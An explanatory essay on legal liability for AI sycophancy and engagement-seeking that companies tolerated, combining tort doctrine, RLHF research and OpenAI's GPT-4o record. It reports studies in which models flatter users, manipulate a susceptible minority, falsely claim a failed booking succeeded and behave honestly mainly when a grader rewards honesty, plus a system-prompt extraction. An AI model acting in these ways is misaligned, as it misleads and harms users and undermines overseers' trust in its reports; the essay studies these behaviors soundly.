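# Legal responsibility for harmful AI behavior that a firm tolerated but did not design

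## What does it mean for a firm to tolerate a harm it did not design?

Training can give an AI system harmful habits that nobody at the company chose. The best known is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users at the expense of the truth or of their own interests. A related habit is engagement-seeking, behavior that prolongs or increases use whether or not this serves the user. Companies sometimes learn of such habits and leave them in place. In the United States, whether they are then liable for the injuries depends mostly on consumer protection statutes and state tort law, the rules under which people who wrongfully harm others must compensate them. By October 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced dozens of private suits and new suits from eight states, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

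### One update, three histories

In a hypothetical case, a company releases an update to its chatbot. A few days later, a man on a blood thinner tells the chatbot that he feels fine and has decided to stop taking the drug. The chatbot warmly praises him for listening to his body. He stops, and three weeks later he has a stroke.

Suppose managers noticed that flattered users come back, so they asked for a more flattering model and the engineers trained one. The managers then intended the flattery, though presumably not the stroke.

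Or suppose that nobody wanted flattery and the harm from it was unforeseeable. The company ran the best tests anyone had and found nothing, and no researcher had described such behavior. Staff withdrew the update the same day the first reports came in.

Suppose that nobody at the company wanted the model to flatter users, but training produced flattery as a by-product of rewarding answers that users rated highly. A week before launch, a tester writes to the team that the new model agrees with everything, even with people who say they are giving up their medicine. The manager reads the message, sees that trial users like the update, and ships it. The flattery is tolerated behavior because nobody intended it, but the company knew of it, or should have, and left it in place.

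Responsibility is hardest to judge when a firm tolerated the behavior. If managers ordered the flattery, they are clearly responsible for it. If nobody could have known about it, nobody is to blame, and the remaining question is who should bear the cost of accidents. The manager who ships despite the tester's warning did not cause the flattery on purpose, but did decide to allow it. How bad that decision was depends on details such as how clear the warning was and what a week's delay would have cost.

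Harm that a firm tolerated but did not design is also the case that best matches how companies build these systems. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a vending machine, whose every response a programmer has fixed in advance, with a spam filter that forms its own rules from examples. Developers do not entirely determine what a trained system does, so "we did not design it to do that" will be true of much chatbot behavior and does little to settle whether the firm is responsible.

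It is getting harder to claim that nobody could have known about flattery in particular. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, list sycophancy among the behaviors that language models pick up in training, citing studies from 2023 and 2024. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a novel or obscure causal path should not by itself make a harm unforeseeable. By that reasoning, a company that knew about flattery should not be able to call a stroke unforeseeable merely because it could not have predicted the particular route from user ratings to the stroke.

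Suppose instead that the tester never wrote because the company never tested for flattery, so nobody there knew about the problem, even though published research had described it and a test would have taken an afternoon. If ignorance were a complete defense, this company would do better in court than the one that ignored its tester, and every firm would have a reason not to look. Under the concept of constructive knowledge, however, courts treat a defendant as knowing what reasonable inquiry would have revealed. At least in negligence claims, the company that never tested is therefore in the same position as the one that ignored its tester. For more serious charges, what people actually knew counts for more.

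### The elements of a claim and the ladder of fault

The usual claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four things that the injured person must ordinarily prove. Applied to the man with the stroke, they are:

- Duty: the company owed him some level of care. A driver owes pedestrians reasonable care, while a doctor owes patients the stricter standard of the medical profession. It is not obvious which of the two a chatbot maker resembles when its product answers medical questions.
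- Breach: the company fell short of that care, for instance by shipping over the tester's warning.
- Causation, in two parts. He would not have had the stroke but for the breach, and the link is direct enough, which typically means that the company could reasonably have anticipated an injury like his. A man who had already thrown the pills away would fail on the first part.
- Damage: a stroke plainly qualifies. Had the chatbot praised a foolish investment instead, his lost savings might not, since courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims over purely economic loss.

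Negligence is one of several levels of fault. The American Law Institute (2010), whose Restatements summarize American common law for judges, opens its volume on physical and emotional harm with the more serious levels, intent and recklessness. The levels are roughly as follows.

| Rung | What it takes | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | The company took reasonable care | Good tests found nothing, and staff withdrew the update once they knew |
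| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk | Nobody tested for flattery, though the risk was well known |
| Recklessness | The company went ahead despite a known, serious risk that a comparatively cheap step would have reduced | The manager understood that patients might stop treatment and turned down an easy fix |
| Intent | The company acted in order to cause the harm, or knew that the harm was substantially certain | The manager wanted users injured, or knew for practical purposes that the injury would follow |

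The managers who ordered flattery did not necessarily intend harm, because they wanted praise and return visits. Intent is harder to judge when a company has hundreds of millions of users, because it may be nearly certain that some of them will come to harm. Allan Brooks, who alleges that ChatGPT drew him into a mental health crisis, claims in Tech Justice Law's *A. Brooks Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) that OpenAI released the product knowing it would cause depression and psychosis in some users. But a maker of kitchen knives is also nearly certain that some buyers will cut themselves, and nobody thinks it intends the cuts, so statistical certainty alone seems too weak a basis for a charge of intent.

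A defendant's degree of fault affects how much it pays. A careless defendant normally pays compensation. Punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish the defendant, are for particularly egregious behavior, and the Congressional Research Service notes that they are more likely where the harm was intentional.

Strict liability does not require proof that the defendant was careless. Its main form here is product liability, in which the claimant must show that a commercial seller sold a product that was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. Courts have justified this partly by reasoning that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss better than the person it injured. Even a company that could not have foreseen the harm might therefore have to pay, if its AI's flattery counts as a defect.

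What must be proved also depends on who sues. In a private suit, the injured person or the family seeks compensation and must prove every element of each claim. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organization that represents many of the people suing OpenAI, announced three more such suits on October 16, 2026. In public enforcement, a government official, usually a state attorney general, sues on behalf of the public for penalties or an order to change the product. The eight states filed on October 14 under their consumer protection laws. A month later, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over allegedly deceptive safety claims and called the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). A deceptive practice is a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and an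 official can in principle prove one without tracing a particular stroke to a particular reply.

The two tracks overlap in Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). A mother suing over her 24-year-old daughter's suicide brings claims for strict liability, negligence and violation of California's unfair competition statute. She seeks both damages and a court order requiring safeguards.

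### Why nobody has to prove what the model intended

The chatbot had no intentions, and the staff did not intend for it to flatter the man. The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that someone may still have done something wrong in such a case.

"The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" starts from the fact that liability in many fields, including free speech, copyright and criminal law, depends on a mental state. Current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so unless the law adapts, a company could shed liability by handing work to software. The paper argues that responsibility lies with the people and companies that use a program, since their use of it affects others. The program resembles an agent, someone who acts on another's behalf, except that it has no intentions and does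 create risks. The paper concludes that courts should apply objective standards, which depend on what a reasonable person would have done or foreseen, not on what anyone was thinking. In practice, the people and firms behind the program would have to take reasonable care and reduce risk by a reasonable amount.

When intentions are missing or hard to discover, judges can already ascribe an intention to someone or apply a standard of conduct that ignores intentions, as they do with a careless driver. Ayres and Balkin would do both. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human defendant would be liable only for recklessness, knowledge or purpose, the people behind the program would have to meet a test of reasonableness. Where humans already face a stricter rule, as trustees and other fiduciaries do, a company using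 AI would face the same rule, so that it could not lighten its duty by substituting a program for a person.

The company could then be liable in three ways. It might be liable for what the program does on its behalf, as an employer is for a delivery driver. It might be liable for careless training or supervision, which Ayres and Balkin compare to defective product design, where courts weigh a design's risks against its usefulness. Or it might be liable for hosting a program that a reasonable person would know may cause harm. Careless training and hosting fit tolerated flattery best. A chatbot discussing someone's medication is not clearly acting on its maker's behalf, but the maker did train it and does keep it online. Gabison and Xian draw a similar parallel with employers who fail to supervise staff. For chatbots that produce false accusations, Ayres and Balkin include a duty to keep updating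 the system as new problems appear. Applied to flattery, this duty would cover a company that learns of the problem only after launch and then does nothing.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the law can drop the mental element for AI programs because its subjective standards exist mainly to protect human liberty, and a program has no liberty to protect. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for online threats must show that the speaker had some understanding that the statements were threatening. The Court reasoned that people would otherwise censor themselves, but fear of a lawsuit would not have that effect on a program.

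Fear of a lawsuit can affect an AI system's maker. A company liable for every foreseeably bad sentence might train its chatbot to refuse all medical questions, depriving users of useful answers. Ayres and Balkin answer part of this concern. They argue that the interests of an AI system's audience would not justify a subjective standard, just as a newspaper that knowingly defames a politician cannot escape liability by pointing out that its readers wanted the story. This is a good reply about constitutional doctrine, but it is less relevant to whether liability would make the product worse. On that question, they rely on the flexibility of negligence.

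They also seem to move too quickly when they write that the law presumes people who injure others intended the consequences. The Restatement passage they cite covers only people who know that the consequences are certain or substantially certain, a much smaller group. This difference matters little for the man with the stroke, since negligence doesn't require intent, but it matters more for punishment. Objective standards can explain why a careless company should compensate him, but they do not show that it deserves punishment. For that, it matters what the manager knew, and the manager, unlike the model, uncontroversially has a mind.

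Other scholars focus more on the AI system itself. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when courts should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that if a model behaves much like someone committing an intentional tort or a crime, that behavior is evidence of the developer's carelessness, and the plaintiff should reach a jury without further proof of it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) goes furthest and proposes sanctioning AI agents directly, because capable agents will sometimes do harm without telling any human. That worry has some force for software that works alone for days, but much less for a chatbot's flattery, which the company can find by testing and train away.

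Calling software an agent risks helping a firm shift responsibility onto the software. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) reports that Air Canada, facing a claim over its website chatbot, suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Ayres and Balkin's conclusion rules out that defense, even though their talk of agents might seem to support it.

### Deliberate design or side effect

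The two sides in the lawsuits describe the same products in incompatible ways. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", as Fortune (2025) reported. Kristie Carrier alleges that the chatbot "performed exactly as OpenAI intended". Both are allegations, and they describe a company like the one that wanted flattery in the invented case.

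However, "deliberate" here could describe either the decision or its result. A company can deliberately train on users' ratings without wanting the flattery that follows, so proof that it chose the training is not proof that it wanted the flattery. The plaintiffs' lawyers seem aware of this. Carrier also pleads that OpenAI "understood, or should have understood" that vulnerable users might form unhealthy attachments, which describes tolerated harm. The states similarly say that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable, and they also call the harms foreseeable and the company reckless, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Neither of those charges requires anyone to have wanted the harm.

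OpenAI's public explanation is that it made a mistake. After it released and then withdrew an especially flattering version of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and conceded that responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for another plaintiff, presents that statement as an admission in the same paragraph that alleges OpenAI built the model to maximize engagement. In court, OpenAI has argued differently, and its answer to the Raine family, quoted by Futurism, attributes the harm to the boy's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company also denied that ChatGPT caused the death and said the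 chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

OpenAI published some of the most useful evidence on whether it planned GPT-4o's sycophancy or could have foreseen it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the effects were unintended and that its guidelines for model behavior discourage sycophancy, which counts against a plan to flatter users. But it also wrote that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", that no pre-launch evaluation tracked it, and that some expert testers had found the new version's behavior slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because trial users liked it. These facts make it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

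OpenAI's case also differs somewhat from that of the manager who ignored a clear warning. Testers' sense that something was off is less specific than a warning that the model will praise a man for giving up his blood thinner, and the missing evaluation looks more like the case of the company that never looked. The account is also OpenAI's own, written a week after the launch. Plaintiffs usually learn what testers actually wrote, and who read it, only through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial.

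## How does training produce sycophancy and engagement-seeking?

According to OpenAI, staff chose the training for the GPT-4o update but did not want the flattery that resulted. A chatbot begins as a language model that has learned to continue text by training on an enormous collection of documents. Developers then adjust it until people like its answers, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method can easily reward flattery without anyone intending it.

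### How a small preference becomes a habit

Developers show people a prompt with two candidate answers and ask which is better. People are too slow to judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores to the choices:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

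Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. If raters choose A 55% of the time, A's score should be about 0.2 above B's. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the chatbot from moving too far from its original behavior.

The score only approximates what the developer wants. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) compares the problem to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. A rater may pick an answer because it is right or because it is pleasant to read, and the recorded choice doesn't show which.

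Suppose the man on the blood thinner could get either of two answers. One explains that feeling fine may mean the drug is working, and tells him to call his doctor before stopping it. The other praises him for listening to his body. Suppose also that each answer's score is a weighted average of accuracy and approval.

| Answer | Accuracy | Approval | Score if approval counts for 50% | Score if approval counts for 60% |
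|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Praise | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The praise scores higher once approval makes up more than about 55% of the total. A manager might raise that weight from 50% to 60% in response to complaints about a cold tone, without thinking about medication. Often nobody sets such a weight, because it is implicit in the choice of raters and their instructions. A company changes the weight more directly when it adds users' thumbs-up ratings to the reward signal, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update.

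Training can also turn raters' slight preference into a model's strong habit. Say the starting model praises the man in 20% of its answers, and raters choose praise over correction 55% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized form of RLHF. If there are only two possible answers, this training multiplies the odds of praise by 55/45 raised to the power β, where β is how strongly it optimizes for the raters' preferences. Praise rises to 23% of answers at β = 1, 65% at β = 10, and 93% at β = 20. If raters had instead chosen correction 55% of the time, training at β = 10 would have cut praise to about 3%.

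More generally, they prove that this kind of training makes a behavior more common when the starting model's answers that show it tend to get higher reward. Under strong optimization pressure, a few answers with extremely high scores can matter more than the average. If the starting model almost never agrees with a given falsehood, training has little agreement to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues also checked how often real reward models favor agreement. For each question in which a user stated a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the top-scoring answer from increasingly large batches, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Training with these reward models would therefore often have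 made answers more honest.

They conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because people tend to like answers that repeat their own misconceptions. If so, thumbs-up ratings are a particularly risky source of reward, since they nearly always come from the person who asked.

### What raters and users reward

The standard early study, Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down, and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also gave warmer feedback on an argument or poem if users said they liked it.

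To find out why, the team had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared, using 23 features such as truthfulness and empathy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, and people also favored truthful answers.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction of a user's misconception 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so RLHF cannot be the whole explanation.

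Newer work casts some doubt on the simple explanation that people like flattery and models learn to provide it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. In three sets of human ratings, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

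The gap depended heavily on who did the rating. When users had made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points among visitors voting on a public website, Chatbot Arena, and −2.3 points among annotators recruited in five countries for a dataset meant to capture diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these ratings, so they cannot say how much flattery each set would produce. Their result is compatible with the amplification argument that a small average preference can do damage if it is concentrated on the wrong questions.

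A model trained on users' ratings of their own conversations can learn behavior worse than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly retrained a small, safety-trained Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, a chatbot playing a therapist was encouraging users to take drugs or steal, because those users rated encouragement highly. A booking assistant claimed that a booking had gone through when its tool had failed.

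Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users susceptible. The model learned to recognize them from cues in their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. This finding is the most relevant to tolerated behavior because the average user's experience would look fine. However, it comes from simulations, and the descriptions of susceptible users often called them gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the researchers report that the result held without that label. The study shows that training on thumbs-up ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not that any company's training has done so.

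### Training for audiences and graders

The evidence on engagement-seeking is thinner. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models to win over simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages, 20 simulated people chose between them, and training reinforced the winning messages. After this training, one version of the Qwen model won about 57.5% of head-to-head contests for social media engagement against the original model.

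Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The headline figure is a 188.6% rise in social media disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. Misrepresentation in the Llama model's sales pitches rose from 2.28% to at most 2.60%, while disinformation in its social media posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same method. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, so at least the gain in persuasiveness was not an artifact of the simulation.

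None of these experiments rewarded a chatbot for prolonging a conversation or bringing users back the next day. Such rewards should work the same way, since training reinforces behavior that correlates with a higher score. If lonely users stay longer when a chatbot discourages them from logging off, a reward for longer sessions would favor discouraging them. This is an inference from how training works, and these studies did not test it.

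A model might also learn to pursue the score itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, trained copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about the grader, then compared the copies' behavior. They used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training.

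In one test, the model had to choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise to be honest. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents claimed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they claimed it rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. If released chatbots behaved this way, a good score on a sycophancy test would be less reassuring, because a model might avoid flattery only where it expected a grader to penalize flattery.

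It is unclear whether this happens generally. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not replicate the effect. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. One hypothesis is that this explains differences between companies.

A trait can spread even if it earns no reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a simulation where reward depends only on an answer's quality. Traits became more common if they happened to accompany good answers and rarer if they accompanied poor ones. Flattery could spread this way if a model's warmest answers also tended to be its clearest, even if no rater cared about warmth.

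Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) has since proposed a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. A company with such measurements could learn why flattery was rising while it could still change the training. But the framework dates from December 3, 2026, so it is of little use in judging what earlier developers should have done.

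### How sycophantic are recent models?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran the broadest recent comparison, covering 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. Their test has 3,298 messages, each written to draw agreement from the model, with notes on whether agreement would be warranted. Another language model grades the replies, and its grades matched human judgments on about 92% of 299 examples and 93% of a further 99.

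The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst, with some Claude models near the bottom of the range. It averaged 14.0% when users seemed open to disagreement and 34.2% when they did not. Models may therefore be least likely to correct the people who most need it.

Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The messages came from synthetic users and were designed to provoke agreement, so these rates do not show how often ordinary users encounter sycophancy. The spread across models suggests that a low rate is achievable, though the study cannot isolate what the developers of the less sycophantic models did differently.

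### What the firm chooses, and what it could predict

A company shapes a model's habits only indirectly, by choosing whose ratings to collect, what goes into the reward signal and how hard to train on it. It also decides which behaviors to test for and whether to release the model.

The distinction between designing a behavior and tolerating it is less clear when a company writes its reward in words. Developers increasingly have one language model grade another's answers against a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for 20 appealing values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A company that trains a model with that rubric has more or less asked for sycophancy, whether or not anyone there read the sentence.

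The measured effect was modest. After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when trained with rubrics stressing these values, compared with 37.9% with a neutral rubric and 36.9% with rubrics stressing the opposite. The researchers had also chosen the 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble.

Warnings about sycophancy, which bear on what developers could have predicted, became more specific over time. Sharma and colleagues trace the concern to a September 2021 blog post by Ajeya Cotra and credit Perez and colleagues with demonstrating sycophancy in 2022.

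| Published | What a developer could now predict | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 (Cotra) | Training on human approval might favor answers that appeal to raters but are flawed | Whether it happened in practice |
| 2022 (Perez and colleagues) | Models may echo the views that users state | Whether products did so in realistic use |
| October 2023 (Sharma and colleagues) | Commercial assistants are sycophantic, and human ratings are partly responsible | How much each stage of training contributes |
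| November 2024 (Williams and colleagues) | Training on thumbs-up ratings can produce manipulation of a susceptible minority | Whether real users' ratings have this effect |
| October 2025 (El and Zou) | Training to win audiences can increase deception | Whether rewarding longer chatbot use does the same |

October 2023 is the most defensible date from which to treat sycophancy as predictable. By then, a leading developer had published evidence of it in commercial products and a plausible cause. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update 18 months later, about five months after the specific warning on thumbs-up ratings. The papers made this kind of behavior predictable, but not how flattering a given update would be, which is a reason to test for its degree. There is no equally good date for engagement-seeking.

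### What it costs to measure and reduce sycophancy

None of these papers reports how much money or staff time the tests took, but the size of the tests gives some idea. At 300 words per reply, one run of the Meta test produces about a million words, a trivial amount for a company with hundreds of millions of users. To check the grader, three researchers labeled 299 examples and five experts settled the labels for 99 more. Sharma and colleagues released their tests and code in 2023, so later developers did not have to start from nothing.

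Some remedies are also easy to implement. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation scored by the Claude 2 reward model with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Answers selected this way were consistently less sycophantic than those selected without the exchange, but the method fell well short of an ideal grader on hard misconceptions. A company can also withhold user profiles from the model when a question calls for correction, though this makes the answers somewhat less personalized.

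Retraining does not have to be enormous. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reports that 100 training steps, or about 51,000 sampled answers, improved an open model with 20 billion parameters on tests of truthfulness and related traits. Results were much weaker on other models, and the training did not target sycophancy specifically.

The larger drawback may be a worse product. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. The method needs a reliable way to detect such agreement, which is hard to build because people often imply their views. It is also unclear how much less helpful a model would become in practice. A poorly designed penalty could produce a chatbot that argues with people who are right, and users may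 give even a well-judged correction fewer thumbs-up than praise.

Targeted manipulation is much harder to catch and fix. Williams and colleagues mixed conventional safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to stop the harmful therapy advice, yet it improved scores on standard safety tests. Having another model filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but the booking assistant switched from lying to talking users out of booking.

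When only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the manipulative model and the original. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting the model's answers to conversations like those it trained on, which only the developer can do. The automated judges they tried could still miss subtle manipulation in those answers.

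## What did firms know, and what did they do?

Published research shows what a careful developer could have predicted about sycophancy. For GPT-4o, there is also a public record of what people inside OpenAI noticed and how quickly they acted, though none of the material cited here comes from court findings. OpenAI published two statements, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on April 29, 2025 and a longer one on May 2. Much of the rest comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. A Wall Street Journal report, which To Vima carried in February 2026, covers the model's retirement.

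| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they could do, and what they did | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | Staff saw users grow dependent on Replika, a companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology | They could restrict such uses. OpenAI and Replika parted ways, and OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content | Press report |
| March 2025 | Chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders got emails from people who said ChatGPT was shedding light on mysteries of the universe | They could search conversations for signs of distress, which the company did not yet do. Altman asked staff to look into the emails | Press report, with an executive on the record |
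| Before April 24 | Expert testers found a new version of GPT-4o slightly off, while trial users liked it | They could hold it back and test for sycophancy. They launched it | Company statement, press report |
| April 24–29 | By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that the behavior was wrong | They changed the model's instructions that night and began a full withdrawal on Monday, which took about 24 hours | Company statement |
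| May–August | Altman had publicly called recent updates too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them | They could return to an older version. They kept this one as the default for over three months | Press report |
| August | Media had reported delusions among users. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and some users objected | They could keep GPT-4o offline. They restored it for paying users within 24 hours | Press report, company statement on the reason |
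| October | OpenAI had estimated how many users showed signs of crisis, and Altman said GPT-4o had harmed some people | They could withdraw it. They sent sensitive conversations to safer models and kept it for paying adults | Company statement, press report |
| January 29–February 13, 2026 | Officials said internally that they had struggled to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm | They removed it from ChatGPT 15 days after announcing the decision | Company statement on the dates, press report on the reason |

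### How the April update got through

OpenAI says its engineers test many small changes to training separately and then combine the promising ones into one model. The April version combined changes to how the model used user feedback, memory of past conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

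This can happen without anyone deciding to care less about honesty. Suppose the main signal makes up 80% of a model's score, and engineers add a new signal with a quarter of the combined weight of the existing ones. The main signal's share falls to 64%, even though its own weight hasn't changed. These figures are hypothetical because OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

Part of the flattery may have come from the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's system prompt, including an instruction to "match the user's vibe". OpenAI confirmed that it changed the prompt on the Sunday night, but did not disclose the old wording. If the hacker's version is genuine, somebody at the company wrote an instruction that was likely to encourage agreement, which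 is closer to design than to an accident of training.

OpenAI ran automated tests of the combined model's personality and of skills such as math and coding. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Expert testers talked to the model at length, in what staff called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's.

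The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, it measured thumbs-up ratings, which were part of what the model had been trained to maximize. A model trained to win users' approval will tend to win it in a trial too, whether or not its answers are good for them. Since OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the expert testers were the check most likely to catch the problem, and the company overrode their doubts. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but it had not yet made their work part of the launch process.

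Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more damaging account of the same decision. Four employees told them that trial users were more likely to come back daily to the new version, known internally as HH. By then, the return rate had become an important measure. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

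OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the channel was informal and nobody mentioned sycophancy in a test report. The difference matters for liability because a channel about sycophancy would mean that staff had identified the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the channel before they describe the launch, but they do not say when the channel was created.

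They do not report that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to maximize return visits. However, choosing the version that brings people back has some of the same effect. Engineers had narrowed many candidates to a handful before the trial, and HH stood out partly because people returned to it. Choosing one model from a handful shapes its behavior much less than thousands of training steps do, but a company that repeated this choice at every update could gradually end up with a product optimized for engagement.

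Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI was still working on such evaluations when it launched HH. This makes it hard to argue that testing was infeasible. It does not show that testing solved the problem, since Anthropic's own models were still sycophantic in its 2023 study.

### The version that stayed

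On April 29, OpenAI told users that they were back on a version "with more balanced behavior". This was GG, from late March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was among the updates Altman meant when he wrote that "the last couple of" them had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI's description could still be accurate, since GG could flatter people too much and still be more balanced than HH. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts included sycophancy scores for the versions, so it is unclear how much less sycophantic GG was.

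Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI stopped at GG because it was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions. That reason is legitimate and unrelated to any wish to flatter. Accepting a harmful behavior for the sake of some other benefit is also a typical way for a company to tolerate it.

Much of the public criticism concerned HH, which was available for less than a week. Two of the deaths behind the lawsuits occurred outside that week. Adam Raine died on April 11, before HH launched, and Alice Carrier died at the beginning of July, more than two months after OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of HH therefore does not answer the claims about those deaths, whatever role ChatGPT played in them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine hospitalizations and three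 deaths, but did not break them down by version.

GPT-5, which became the default in August, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o at the same time. It reversed that decision within 24 hours after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers needed more time to move their work to newer models and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

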